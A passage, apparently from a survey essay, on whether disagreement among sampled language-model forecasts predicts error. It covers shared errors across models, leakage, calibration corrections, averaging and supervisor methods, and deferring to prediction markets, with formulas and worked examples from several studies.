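where G is Gemini Pro's forecast and H is Claude Haiku's. If Gemini Pro says 70% and Claude Haiku says 30%, the formula gives about 60%. If the two forecasts are reversed, it gives about 40%. The spread is 20 points in both cases.

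The formula uses the direction of the difference between two particular models to forecast the outcome. It therefore doesn't measure spread, which has no direction and is supposed to predict the size of the error. Douven specifies in the body of the paper that by "diversity" he means models whose errors are only weakly correlated, not estimates that lie far apart.

The formula scored 0.243 on the 94 clean questions, while the average of all 15 models scored 0.313. Most of this improvement comes from staying close to 50%. G and H both lie between 0 and 1, so the formula can only give forecasts between about 27% and 73%, and a constant 50% would have scored 0.25. The remaining 0.007 improvement may well be chance.

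### Designing a better test

The safest protection against leakage is to use live questions and record every forecast before the outcome is known. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reads news from 125 websites each day and writes questions that resolve the next day. Such questions produce many results quickly, although the results may not carry over to questions that take months to resolve.

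Chen and colleagues also separate the search for evidence from the forecast. One group of agents searches while the question is open, and another produces the probability from the stored results. A researcher could therefore run the forecasting step fifty times later on, without any risk that a new search will find the answer. The model would still need a training cutoff before the event.

Researchers should also decide in advance how many runs to make, how to measure spread, and how to combine the forecasts. In Ramdowar's results on direction, whether agreement predicts accuracy depends on how the forecasts are combined. When at least six of the seven perspectives agreed on whether a price would rise, fall or stay flat, the direction of their average forecast was right 53.21% of the time, compared with 44.11% when fewer agreed. Using the majority's direction instead of the average's raises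 accuracy with less agreement to 54.27%, which removes the benefit of agreement.

The next step is to control for the mean forecast, m, by subtracting m(1 − m), the expected score of a calibrated forecast, from the actual Brier score of m on each question. When m is 15%, the difference is −0.105 if the event doesn't happen and 0.595 if it does. For a calibrated forecaster, these differences average zero at every value of m, even though the raw scores are higher near 50%. If the differences rise with spread, either spread identifies miscalibrated forecasts or the forecaster's miscalibration depends on m. To tell these apart, researchers can compare wide and narrow spreads within small ranges of m, or first correct the mean forecasts for general overconfidence using a separate set of questions.

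This still leaves difficulty that the model failed to notice. When a model says 15% and its runs disagree, the events might happen 25% of the time. Perhaps no forecaster could have done much better than forecasting 25% for each event, or perhaps a better forecaster could have separated the events that happened from those that didn't. Comparing the model's forecasts with an outside forecast helps distinguish these cases. Past frequencies can provide one for questions built from a public data series, and prediction markets provide one for many others.

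Let g be the market price when the model makes its forecast. Subtract the market's Brier score from the model's:

(m − o)² − (g − o)²

If the market is calibrated given both forecasts, the expected value of this difference is (m − g)². For example, suppose the model's forecast is 30% and the market's is 20%. The model scores 0.05 worse than the market if the event doesn't happen and 0.15 better if it does. When such events happen 20% of the time, the model averages 0.01 worse, which equals (0.3 − 0.2)².

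So researchers can run a preliminary test before any question resolves by checking whether the model is further from the market price where its runs disagree more. This is much less noisy than using outcomes, because each question gives 0.01 directly instead of −0.15 or 0.05 depending on the outcome. But it assumes that the market is right on average, so it cannot replace the test on outcomes. For example, *ForecastGym* includes a question on which the decisive information was already on the web and every model moved ahead of the market. The model must also not see the market price, because it might copy it.

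*When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) uses a similar design to test whether a model can improve on an external forecast such as a market price. In the main version, the model is given the question, the date and the resolution criteria, but not the external forecast. The paper distinguishes between a model that should replace the market and one that is worse than the market but can still help correct it. It uses "disagreement" to mean the gap between the model's forecast and the market's. This differs from spread, because a model can return the same forecast on every run and still be 30 points away from the market.

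An error-against-coverage curve shows how useful the spread would be in practice. It plots the average Brier score for the 10% of questions with the narrowest spread, then for the narrowest 20%, and so on. If spread is informative, the score should fall as coverage shrinks. The curve needs at least two others for comparison. One ranks the questions by how far the mean forecast is from 50%, which doesn't require the spread. The other shows the market's score on the questions selected by spread. If the market's score falls just as much, ranking by spread has selected easier questions, as it did for Ramdowar, rather than questions on which the model is especially good.

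### How many questions a test needs

The relationship between spread and error may be quite weak and still be useful. In the earlier example of 1,300 questions with a mean forecast of 15%, the average error was almost twice as large on the questions with a wide spread as on the others. But the correlation between having a wide spread and the Brier score was only about 0.15, because most of the variation in scores came from whether each event happened.

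To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation r at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about

(2.80 / arctanh r)² + 3

independent questions. This is about 194 questions for a correlation of 0.2, 347 for 0.15 and 782 for 0.1. The formula assumes roughly normal data, and Brier scores are strongly skewed, so these figures are only a guide.

Schoenegger and colleagues tested their crowd of 12 models on 31 questions. With that many questions, the 95% margin around a correlation of zero is about ±0.35, so a study could easily miss a useful signal or report a strong one by chance. Douven's 94 clean questions would be enough to detect a correlation of about 0.29, and the 1,614 questions of Dai and colleagues would be enough to detect one of about 0.07 if the questions were independent.

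Estimating spread from only a few runs increases the number of questions a study needs. If noise from using five runs shrinks a true correlation of 0.2 to 0.16, the study needs about 304 questions instead of 194. More runs per question can remove most of this increase, but a study with fifty runs on each of 31 questions still has only 31 outcomes.

Related questions increase the requirements further. A question about who wins an election, another about the margin and a third about turnout may all depend on the same swing in the vote. If each group has k questions, the variance of an estimated relationship between spread and error rises by a factor of about

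1 + (k − 1) × (correlation of spreads within a group) × (correlation of errors within a group)

Alur and colleagues, for example, asked about each market as of five dates. If spreads on the same market correlate 0.6 between dates and errors correlate 0.9, their 1,610 questions carry about as much information as 510 independent ones, a reduction by a factor of about 3.2. That would still be enough to detect a correlation of about 0.12 between spread and error.

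Researchers can allow for this by resampling whole groups instead of single questions when they estimate the margin of error. Ramdowar resampled each asset together with its four outcomes and, as a further check, resampled 16 blocks made up of whole industries and asset types. Neither method can account for an event that affects all the groups at once, such as a market crash, because that requires forecasts from additional, separate periods.

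## Errors that all the samples share

Five runs of a model might return 10%, 12%, 12%, 13% and 13% for an event that has a 40% chance given everything publicly known. The mean forecast is 12% and the spread is about 1 point. A developer who trusts narrow spreads will trust this forecast, although it is 28 points too low.

We can think of each sampled forecast as the chance π that a fully informed forecaster would give, plus a shared error b, plus noise that differs from run to run. If the noise is independent between runs and has variance σ², the expected Brier score of the mean of K runs is

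π(1 − π) + b² + σ² / K

In the example, the event's own unpredictability contributes π(1 − π) = 0.24, the shared error contributes 0.078, and the noise contributes less than 0.0001. More runs would reduce only the noise. The spread depends only on σ, so it can indicate a shared error only if b tends to be large on the same questions as σ.

Models often agree on wrong answers outside forecasting too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models failed a multiple-choice question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but it was not possible to tell which one from the vote.

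### Where shared errors come from

All runs of one model use the same parameters, so they share any errors it learned in training. Models from different companies also learn from much of the same public text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares 2,485 pairs of models on HELM, a collection of standard tests. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Coming from the same company raised this rate by only about two percentage points, so most of the overlap must have another cause, such as shared training text or plausible wrong answers in the tests. More accurate models also agreed more often when they were wrong. If forecasts follow the same pattern, agreement between models will become less reassuring as they improve.

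A misleading article can also affect every run, as the mistaken brief on Frontier Airlines did. Separate searches only partly protect against this, because many outlets reprint the same agency story. A developer could measure the effect of one bad article by adding a false report to some prompts and comparing the shift in the mean forecast with the change in the spread.

All the runs can also miss the same development. Aitchison and colleagues included a question about whether Haley Stevens would announce her candidacy for the US Senate in Michigan before May 2025, which she did. Suppose a local paper had printed the launch date and no search had found it. Every run would then rely on how often politicians declare within a few weeks, and the runs would agree on a low probability. If nobody outside the campaign had known the date, the same low probability might have been a good forecast. We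 therefore can't tell from a single confident miss whether the runs shared an error or the event was hard to foresee.

Finally, models may generally overestimate the chance of "yes". The 12 models that Schoenegger and colleagues tested did, and the same bias appears in a larger study of three well-known models.

### Three models on 568 questions

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Theodor Spiro gave 568 resolved Metaculus questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models saw only the title and background of each question and had to reply with only a number. On average, GPT-4o's forecasts were 11.8 points too high, Claude's were 7.1 points too high and Gemini's were 14.0 points too high. Averaging the three models' forecasts would leave a bias of 11 points.

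A uniform bias like this is the easiest shared error to fix, because we can estimate it from past questions. Subtracting it from every forecast lowers the Brier score by the square of the bias, as long as no forecast falls below zero. This would lower the score by about 8% for GPT-4o, 3% for Claude and 11% for Gemini, so most of the error has other causes.

Spiro also calculated each model's error on each question, p − o, and correlated the errors between models. The correlation was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini, with a mean of 0.77. The general bias towards "yes" does not affect these figures, because a correlation ignores each model's average error. Spiro concludes that the three models are in effect "a single oracle with noise".

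To see what such a correlation means for averaging, suppose K forecasters' errors all have variance v and every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is

v (1 + (K − 1)ρ) / K

If the errors were independent, the variance would be v divided by the number of forecasters. The effective number of forecasters is the number of independent ones that would give the same variance:

K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

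This equals K when ρ is 0, and 1 when ρ is 1. For three models and a correlation of 0.77, it is about 1.2. Spiro gives about 1.3, which is 1/ρ, the formula's limit as the number of models grows.

### What a correlation of 0.77 tells us

The trouble with this figure is that both errors contain the same outcome. Imagine two random number generators whose forecasts have nothing to do with each other or with the event. When the event happens, both errors shift down by 1, so the errors are correlated even though the forecasts aren't. Their covariance is the variance of the outcome, and the correlation is

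variance of outcome / (variance of outcome + variance of forecast)

If half the events happen, the outcome has a variance of 0.25. If the forecasts have a standard deviation of 20 points, their variance is 0.04. The correlation between the errors is then 0.25 / 0.29, or about 0.86, which is higher than the 0.77 that Spiro found for real models.

This baseline is lower for skilled forecasters, but still above zero. Suppose two calibrated models make forecasts with a variance of 0.10, and their forecasts are correlated only because both track the outcome. Their forecasts will average 40 points higher for events that happen than for events that don't, whereas perfect forecasts would average 100 points higher. Both models share this 60-point shortfall, which gives their errors a covariance of 0.6² × 0.25 = 0.09. The variance of each model's errors is 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15, so the correlation is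 0.60. A correlation of 0.77 lies between this value and the value for two useless forecasters, and neither pair shares any particular mistake. We therefore can't tell from the correlation alone how far the three models' mistakes overlap.

The effective number has the same problem. Three of the random number generators would count as 1.1 forecasters, although averaging them removes two thirds of the variance in their forecasts, the most that averaging three can remove. The formula correctly shows that averaging reduces the total error very little, but most of that error comes from the outcome. Spiro also compares 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between the errors of people in crowds. That comparison is fair only if the human figures also come from yes-or-no questions, where the outcome inflates the correlation in the same way.

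A better measure would hold the outcome fixed. Among the events that happened, o is always 1, so the correlation between two models' errors equals the correlation between their forecasts. For the random number generators, this correlation would be zero, as it should be. The same calculation works for the events that didn't happen.

Even this measure would count some shared knowledge as shared error. Some of the events that happened were easy to see coming, and any two good models will give them higher probabilities than the surprises. Researchers should therefore also hold an outside forecast fixed. Spiro could use the Metaculus community's forecast, which had a Brier score of 0.084. If Claude's forecasts are low where GPT-4o's are low among events that happened and that the community gave about 60%, the two models probably share mistakes that the community didn't make. With only 568 questions,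 a regression that controls for the outcome and the community forecast would be more practical than sorting questions into small groups.

The study also has a leakage problem, because the questions resolved between 2019 and 2025 and the models could have learned many of the outcomes in training. Spiro flagged 154 questions as probably leaked because all three models had put more than 95% on the correct outcome. Without them, the mean correlation was 0.78. But this filter misses any question whose outcome leaked to only one or two models. It also removes questions that all three models got right with high confidence while keeping every question that all three got wrong, so shared mistakes are overrepresented in the remaining questions.

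The filter removes questions on which the models were confident and right, so the very low scores we calculated earlier for those questions are not separate evidence of memory. The published scores also don't quite fit the filter. A forecast within five percentage points of the outcome scores at most 0.0025, but the published averages imply scores almost ten times as high on the excluded questions for both GPT-4o and Claude.

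The results may also not apply to current systems. All three models are old by now, had no access to search, and were prompted not to explain their reasoning.

Spiro suggests that the models took their biases from human writing. Across five topics, the models' average bias correlated 0.87 with that of the Metaculus community on questions from before ChatGPT's release, and −0.28 on later questions. On the earlier technology questions, both overrated the chance of "yes" by 25 percentage points. The earlier questions support the idea only weakly, because they cover just five topics and only 16 of them were about technology. If, by chance, unusually few of those 16 events happened, both the models and the community would seem to overrate "yes".

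### Shared error when the answer is known

Questions with a definite numerical answer avoid much of this difficulty, because the answer doesn't depend on an unpredictable event. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, used Fermi problems, which ask for quantities that people can usually only estimate roughly. They collected 2.5 million answers to 529 problems from 15 open models, about 350 per model on each problem, and measured errors in powers of ten.

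They split each error into the model's average error on that problem, which all its samples share, and a remainder that differs between samples. For the typical model, the shared part made up about 91% of the variance in its errors. By the formula for the effective number, 30 samples then count as about 1.1 independent samples. Combining the 30 samples reduced the typical model's error by only 1.7%. If the samples had scattered around the right answer, combining them would have reduced the error by 74% to 79%.

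The average errors of two models on the same problem also correlated (0.83), partly because every model overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. After Fortuna and Bertalanič removed the linear trend with the size of the true answer, the correlation was still about 0.69. Removing the trend is similar to holding the outcome fixed, so the remaining correlation is better evidence of shared mistakes than Spiro's correlation. It doesn't identify the cause, which could be common training text or something about the problems. Errors in the answer key seem to explain little of the correlation.

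These models were fairly small and answered a different kind of question, so the 91% may not apply to event forecasts. But in the forecasting systems we looked at earlier, only a small share of the error varied between runs, which also suggests that samples tend to share their errors.

Fortuna and Bertalanič also tested a debate procedure. Over three rounds, each run received the others' answers and revised its own. The spread within a team fell by 93%, while the shared part of the error hardly changed. Agreement after such an exchange is almost no evidence of accuracy, so a developer who wants to use the spread should record it before the runs exchange answers.

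A developer can also raise the effective number of samples while making their average forecast worse. Suppose the shared error has a variance of 0.09 and the noise has a variance of 0.01. The correlation between samples is 0.9, and five samples count as 1.1 independent ones. If the developer makes the samples noisier, so that the noise also has a variance of 0.09, the correlation falls to 0.5 and five samples count as 1.7, but the variance of their average error rises from 0.092 to 0.108. Fortuna and Bertalanič point out that a lower correlation is an improvement only if the shared error shrinks and the combined answer gets better.

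### Models also make different mistakes

If all models made the same errors, combining them would never help. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues tested whether two weaker models can together match a stronger one. They took forecasts by 70 models from ForecastBench and formed 16 overlapping groups of models that had answered at least 1,000 of the same questions. In each group, they combined every pair of models except the one with the best Brier score. They fitted each pair's weights on half of the questions and scored the pair on the other half. In 11 of the 16 groups, at least one pair of weaker models matched or beat the best model.

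This result is weaker than it sounds, because some groups contain more than 100 pairs and Peng and colleagues picked the best pair by its score on the test questions. Among that many, some will do well by luck. Across all 1,121 pairs, 28% matched or beat the best model in their group, and only 6% did with a plain average instead of fitted weights.

The fitted weights can also correct a shared error because they don't have to add up to 1. In one group, the best pair was 0.53 times Claude 3.5 Sonnet's forecast plus 0.13 times GPT-4o's, so if both models forecast 60%, the combined forecast is about 40%. This corrects for overestimating the probability of "yes", even if both models overestimate it equally. In the five groups where pairs beat the best single model most clearly, the best pair's weights add up to between 0.66 and 0.79. In seven groups made up mainly of newer models, the weights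 add up to about 1, so the newer models may overestimate "yes" less.

Peng and colleagues tested this explanation by recalibrating each weaker model on its own. The best recalibrated model matched or beat the strongest original model in 7 of the 16 groups, but matched the best pair in only 2. Recalibration therefore explains part of the gain, but probably not all of it. However, the comparison favored the pairs because there were many more of them to choose from.

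I find the plain average more convincing because it involves no fitting. It scored at least as well as both of its members for 66% of the pairs. By the ambiguity decomposition, if two models have Brier scores of 0.16 and 0.18, their average beats the better one only if the average s² is more than 0.01, which means that their forecasts typically differ by more than 20 points. So for many pairs, a substantial part of the error is not shared. But larger teams brought little further improvement. A weaker team matched or beat the best model in 11 groups for teams of two, 12 for teams of three, and 11 each for teams of four and five.

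How much a second model adds depends on which model it is. Aitchison and colleagues tested newer models on 113 Metaculus questions and compared their forecasts directly, so the shared outcome could not inflate the similarity. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 forecast much like Gemini 3 Pro, while Grok 4 and a version of gpt-oss-120b with extra training in forecasting differed more. The best team of five samples contained two from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. Excluding Grok lowered the team's score by about 1.7 points on Metaculus's scale, where a constant 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Excluding either GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1 points, since each could largely replace the other.

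These differences are small and come without margins of error, but they suggest that agreement between GPT-5 and Gemini is weaker confirmation than agreement between either of them and Grok. However, similar forecasts do not necessarily mean shared mistakes, because two good models with the same evidence should often agree.

### Training can make samples agree

A language model's spread also depends on how its developers trained it. Ville Satopää and colleagues' 2021 bias–information–noise model is a useful way to think about this. Bias is forecasting too high or too low overall. Information is the part of the variation in forecasts that correlates with the outcomes, and noise is the rest. A forecaster who gives 70% to events that happen and 30% to events that don't has a lot of information. If another forecaster's forecasts vary just as widely but are unrelated to the outcomes, that variation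 is all noise.

Noise in this sense includes more than variation between runs. If one bad article raises every run's forecast on one question and another lowers every run's forecast on the next, both shifts count as noise, but neither widens the spread.

For *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues trained copies of gpt-oss-120b on 7,076 questions about news events, rewarding each copy with a different scoring rule. At each step, the copy made eight forecasts of the same event, and training made the forecasts that scored above their average more likely. The researchers then drew five forecasts from each copy for each of 965 other questions. The table compares the original model with the copies trained on the logarithmic score and the Brier score. The last three rows give estimates of how much each change contributed to the improvement, as a percentage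 of the original model's Brier score.

| | Original model | Logarithmic reward | Brier reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score of one sample | 0.1861 | 0.1653 | 0.1648 |
| Brier score of the median of five | 0.1788 | 0.1627 | 0.1610 |
| Gain from taking the median | 0.0073 | 0.0026 | 0.0038 |
| Less bias | | 6.1% | 5.8% |
| More information | | 1.3% | 3.7% |
| Less noise | | 2.6% | 0.4% |

The two trained copies score almost the same, and both improved mainly by becoming less biased. The rest of the improvement came mostly from reduced noise under the logarithmic reward and mostly from added information under the Brier reward. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds for each of these rewards, the small difference in scores reversed, but the two rewards still differed in the same way on noise and information.

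The ambiguity decomposition shows how training can reduce noise without adding information. A single sample scores s² worse on average than the mean forecast, so a model rewarded for single samples can improve either by moving its mean forecast closer to the truth or by scattering its samples less around the same mean. Suppose its samples on some question are 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% before training, and 28%, 29%, 30%, 31% and 32% afterwards. The average score of a single sample improves by about 0.02 and the spread falls from 14 points to 1.4, but the mean forecast is still 30%, so its accuracy is unchanged.

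Something like this probably happened in part during training. The gain from taking the median of five samples fell by about two thirds under the logarithmic reward and by about half under the Brier reward. If we treat the median as roughly equal to the mean, these gains imply a typical spread of about 8.5 points for the original model, 5 after training with the logarithmic reward and 6 with the Brier reward. The Brier-trained copy's samples moved closer together even though its estimated noise hardly changed, which is another reason to distinguish spread from noise.

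A spread of 7 points would thus be unusually narrow for the original model but unusually wide for the copy trained on the logarithmic score. A developer who flags every forecast with a spread above 7 points would flag far fewer after the training, even on questions where the mean forecast had not improved. The developer has to set any such threshold from the same model's record on resolved questions, and set it again whenever the model changes.

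## What forecasting systems do when their samples disagree

When ten runs of a forecasting system return ten different probabilities, the system must either issue a single forecast or abstain. Most systems average the runs. Others search for the facts on which the runs differ, rescale the probability, or leave the question to a market or a human crowd. Each response suits a particular cause of disagreement and may do harm when the cause is different.

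### Averaging

A developer who averages the runs assumes that they scatter at random around a common view, so that high and low errors cancel. The developer then doesn't need to know which run is right.

Theeventual score hardly depends on which kind of average is used. On 498 ForecastBench questions, Alur and colleagues scored 0.1140 with the mean of ten runs, 0.1138 with the median, and 0.1142 with a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest forecasts. On Halawi and colleagues' validation questions, the mean, median and trimmed mean of six forecasts scored between 0.1649 and 0.1656.

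These scores are close because the averages themselves are close. The median can't differ from the mean by more than s, and for roughly symmetric samples it differs by much less. If another kind of average differs from m by δ, its Brier score differs by

δ² + 2δ(m − o)

When the direction of δ is unrelated to the error of the mean, the second term averages zero. A typical gap of 2 points then adds only 0.0004 to the squared error, while chance would typically shift the measured difference over 498 questions by about 0.0006. All three averages also keep the error that the runs share, which is usually much larger.

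The choice between mean and median matters more when one run is far from the rest. The three Frontier Airlines forecasts of 8%, 8% and 46% have a mean of about 21% and a median of 8%. Using the median amounts to treating the 46% as a mistake, which is wrong if only that run accounted for something important. The median has the better expected score if the true chance is below about 14%, the midpoint between the median and the mean.

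Averaging helps more when the runs scatter more. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, averaged ten runs of a GPT-5.1 forecaster and improved its Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1417. This gain is more than twice what the AIA Forecaster got from ten runs, and implies a typical spread of about 10 percentage points.

A developer can also try to make the runs agree. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Kevin Murphy has each run keep a structured summary of its evidence and update it after every search. On market questions, this cut the average spread from 9.4 to 3.0 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 10.5 to 3.2 with Gemini 3 Flash, and both models became more accurate. With GPT-5.4, the spread rose slightly and accuracy did not improve. This again compares whole systems, not individual questions. The prompts also included the market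 price, so the summaries may have reduced the spread by keeping the runs closer to that price.

### Searching on the points of disagreement

Further research helps if the runs disagree because some of them missed or misread a fact that a search can settle. The AIA Forecaster's supervisor relies on this being the reason they disagree. It reads the reasoning of all ten runs, identifies where they disagree, and searches on those points, for example by looking up a base rate or checking one run's factual claim. It then proposes a new forecast and rates its confidence that the change is in the right direction as high, medium or low. The system issues the new forecast if that confidence is high and otherwise keeps the mean of the ten runs' forecasts.

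Alur and colleagues compared this supervisor with two that can read the forecasts but not search.

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Supervisor that searches | 0.1125 |
| Mean of ten runs | 0.1140 |
| Supervisor that reads the runs and writes a new forecast | 0.1168 |
| Supervisor that reads the runs and picks one | 0.1191 |
| One run drawn at random (two published figures) | 0.1182 and 0.1199 |

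A supervisor that only read the runs did worse than a simple average of their forecasts. When Alur and colleagues looked at the reasoning, they found that the supervisor gave too much weight to outliers. Suppose nine runs return 10% and one returns 60%, so the mean is 15%. A supervisor that gives the outlier too much weight might answer 35%. If the true probability is 15%, answering 35% instead of the mean raises the expected Brier score by 0.04.

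A supervisor that can't search has no new evidence, so it has to judge the runs by how convincing their arguments are. An argument built on the wrong base rate can be as fluent as one built on the right one. The supervisor that picked a single run did about as well as a random draw, which suggests that its choice depended little on how accurate the runs were. Halawi and colleagues got a similar result when GPT-4 read six forecasts and merged them. The merged forecast scored 0.1691, worse than the six forecasts' average individual score of 0.1676.

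The comparison between the supervisors isn't quite fair, because the one that searches falls back on the mean whenever it is unsure. Alur and colleagues don't report a reading-only supervisor that does the same, so some of the difference may come from caution instead of search. The gain over the mean is only 0.0015, and they give no margin of error. Kevin Murphy found in preliminary tests that a similar supervisor did worse than the mean, though he gives no scores and doesn't mention a fallback.

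Having a model read the sampled forecasts may work better when developers train it on outcomes. Yuan and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to revise a forecast after reading ten runs on the same question, including their reasoning. Without any new search, this improved on a single run's Brier score by 8.9%, compared with 6.6% for averaging ten runs. Their main version instead reads forecasts of related questions, such as whether a candidate will lose or will win by at least five points. This version improved the score by 9.3%, but by only 2.7% when they removed the written reasoning. Its advantage over plain averaging could be due to chance (p = 0.21).

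Yuan and colleagues asked GPT-5.1, without further training, to make related forecasts consistent. It saw the forecasts but not the reasoning behind them, and its changes made the score 4.0% worse. From the numbers alone, a model can tell that two forecasts contradict each other, but not which one to change.

The supervisor searches only where the runs disagree, so even a good one will probably miss mistakes that all the runs share, such as the impossible claim about 1 May in the Frontier forecasts.

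The AIA supervisor examines every question, whatever the spread. In the ideal case described earlier, finding out which sample is right improves the expected score by s², so a developer with a smaller budget could run the supervisor only on questions with a wide spread.

### Pushing forecasts away from 50%

Rescaling assumes that the combined forecast is wrong in a predictable direction. Alur and colleagues argue that language models hedge towards 50%, so a model might forecast 60% for an event with an 85% chance. They suspect that training on human ratings of the models' answers causes this. Halawi and colleagues suspect that safety training is why their system rarely gave low probabilities.

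In one of Alur and colleagues' examples, the model forecast whether César Cielo's world record in the 50-metre freestyle would survive another month. The record had stood for 14 years, and the model calculated a chance of over 99% that it would survive any given week, but it lowered its forecast from 98% to 97% to allow for unlikely events. Another example is less convincing. The model gave a 60% chance that a bond index would rise over a month, and similar indices had risen in about 61% of months. The index did rise, but a single outcome doesn't show that 60% was too cautious.

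To correct for hedging, the AIA Forecaster multiplies the log-odds of its forecast by √3, or about 1.73:

ln(p̂ / (1 − p̂)) = √3 × ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the original forecast and p̂ the adjusted one. A forecast of 50% stays the same, while 60% becomes 67%, 70% becomes 81% and 85% becomes 95%. Adjusting the mean of ten runs improved the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. This gain of 0.0064 is larger than the gain from averaging ten runs and more than four times the gain from the supervisor. The published score of the full system, which includes the supervisor, is also 0.1076, so it is unclear whether the supervisor still helps after the adjustment.

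Alur and colleagues point out that the correction helps only when the original forecast is on the right side of 50%. Over many questions, being on the right side isn't enough. For example, moving forecasts from 70% to 81% improves the average score only if the events happen more than about 76% of the time, the midpoint between the two forecasts. If they happen 72% of the time, the adjustment makes the average score worse by about 0.008, even though the original forecasts were on the right side.

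The right factor therefore depends on the forecaster. When Yuan and colleagues applied the same √3 to their GPT-5.1 forecaster, its Brier score worsened by 1.7%. This may be partly because their formula scales single runs, and noise already makes some of those too extreme. Kevin Murphy found no clear overall gain from recalibrating Gemini 3.1 Pro. Halawi and colleagues' system was already well calibrated, and standard corrections didn't improve it.

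### Different information or random scatter

Another argument for pushing an average away from 50% applies to forecasters who hold different information. Suppose two analysts both start at 50% on whether a candidate will win. One sees a favourable poll, the other sees strong fundraising figures, and each moves to 70%. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 7/3, so if the two are independent given the outcome, someone who knew both would have odds of 49 to 9, or about 84%. The average of 70% is too cautious because each analyst's forecast leaves out what the other knows.

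Suppose two runs of one model read the same poll and fundraising figures, and both return 70%. Their agreement adds no evidence, so there is no reason to raise the combined forecast above 70% unless the model's forecasts are generally too close to 50%.

Runs that search separately fall between samples that share the same evidence and people with private information. Kevin Murphy shows five runs on one question that all started at 50% and ended with a spread of 20 points because their searches turned up different evidence. Moving the average of such runs further from 50% may be partly justified. But unlike two people with private information, the runs can share everything they found. Pooling their evidence and forecasting again avoids having to guess how far to move the average.

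Random scatter can also pull a plain average towards 50%. Suppose a model's typical forecast is 95%, but one run is two units of log-odds lower and another is two units higher, giving 72% and 99.3%. The plain average of the two is about 86%, while averaging their log-odds gives 95%. A fixed correction factor would be right for only one size of spread.

### Does any system set the factor by spread?

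In that last example, a wider spread calls for a larger push away from 50%. If scattered runs instead show that the model knows too little to justify its average, a wider spread calls for a pull towards 50%. Kevin Murphy tested the second idea. His system averages the log-odds of the runs and multiplies the result by

α = max(f, 1 − c × spread in log-odds)

The constant c sets how strongly a given spread pulls the forecast towards 50%, and f is the minimum value of α. For example, with c = 0.2 and f = 0.5, a spread of 1 in log-odds gives α = 0.8, which changes an 85% forecast to 80%.

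Murphy chose c and f by cross-validation, which tests each setting on questions left out of the fitting. On 400 questions with five runs each, the result was α = 1, which means no adjustment. Spread therefore didn't help to correct that system's forecasts, though it might still have predicted their errors. The rule only pulls forecasts inward, so this test couldn't show whether pushing them outward would help when the runs agree.

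Yuan and colleagues tested a different adjustment that uses spread. They moved a single forecast towards the average forecast for a group of related questions, by a fraction

σ² / (σ² + τ²)

Here σ² is the variance of ten runs on the question and τ² estimates how much the probabilities in the group really differ. If σ² is 0.01 and τ² is 0.03, the forecast moves a quarter of the way to the target. This adjustment improved the Brier score by 1.6%, compared with 0.9% for a version that used the same noise estimate for every question in a group. The difference suggests that the spread on individual questions may be useful, but the two versions also use different formulas. Simply averaging the same ten runs improved the score by 6.6%. The target is also poor, because each group usually includes the opposite of the original question, and a forecast of 10% should not move towards one of 90%.

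The system in *LEAP* (2026) applies a similar idea to evidence before forecasting. A language model judges several times how strongly a piece of evidence favours each possible answer. If the judgements disagree, the system gives that evidence less weight, on the assumption that disagreement means the evidence is unclear. The developers fixed the rule's constants before the final evaluation and did not tune them to individual test tasks or models.

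### Declining a question or deferring to a crowd

A forecasting system can also decline to answer a question, or defer to a market or crowd. Declining makes sense only if the system is likely to be wrong when its samples disagree. Deferring also requires the market or crowd to do better than the system on those questions.

Halawi and colleagues tested selective forecasting using criteria other than spread. On their validation questions, their system did best relative to the human crowd when the crowd's forecast was between 30% and 70%, at the first three of five forecast dates, and when its search found at least five relevant articles. They then applied these conditions to the test questions. The last column combines the system's forecast with the crowd's, giving the crowd four times the system's weight in the first row and equal weight in the others.

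| Forecasts included | System | Crowd | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.179 | 0.149 | 0.146 |
| Crowd between 30% and 70% | 0.238 | 0.240 | 0.233 |
| First three dates | 0.186 | 0.162 | 0.159 |
| At least five articles | 0.175 | 0.142 | 0.140 |
| All three conditions | 0.240 | 0.247 | 0.237 |

The three conditions together selected 22% of the forecasts. The events were hard for both the system and the crowd. The system's Brier score on them was a third higher (worse) than its overall score, but still 0.007 better than the crowd's. That lead is modest evidence that the system was better on these events, since Halawi and colleagues put it at just over 1.5 standard errors.

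A developer who skipped the questions with the largest expected errors would have dropped these forecasts. If we treat them as 22% of the total score, the system would score about 0.162 on the rest and the crowd about 0.121. The system's average would look better, but it would trail the crowd by 0.040 instead of 0.030.

A rule based on spread has the same problem. If a wide spread marks events that are hard for everyone, deferring to the market on them gains little. The developer should therefore first check whether the gap between the system's error and the market's grows with spread.

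Deferring entirely to the market is also often worse than combining its price with the system's forecast. On Alur and colleagues' set of prediction markets, the market scored 0.111 and the AIA Forecaster 0.126 (lower is better), but a combination with about a third of the weight on the AIA Forecaster scored 0.106. On easier market questions from ForecastBench, the AIA Forecaster alone scored 0.075, and adding the market price made the score slightly worse.

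*When Do Language Models Add Value?*, by Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, explains why a weaker forecaster can still help. Let g be the market's forecast and f the model's, and move a fraction λ of the way from the market to the model:

g + λ(f − g)

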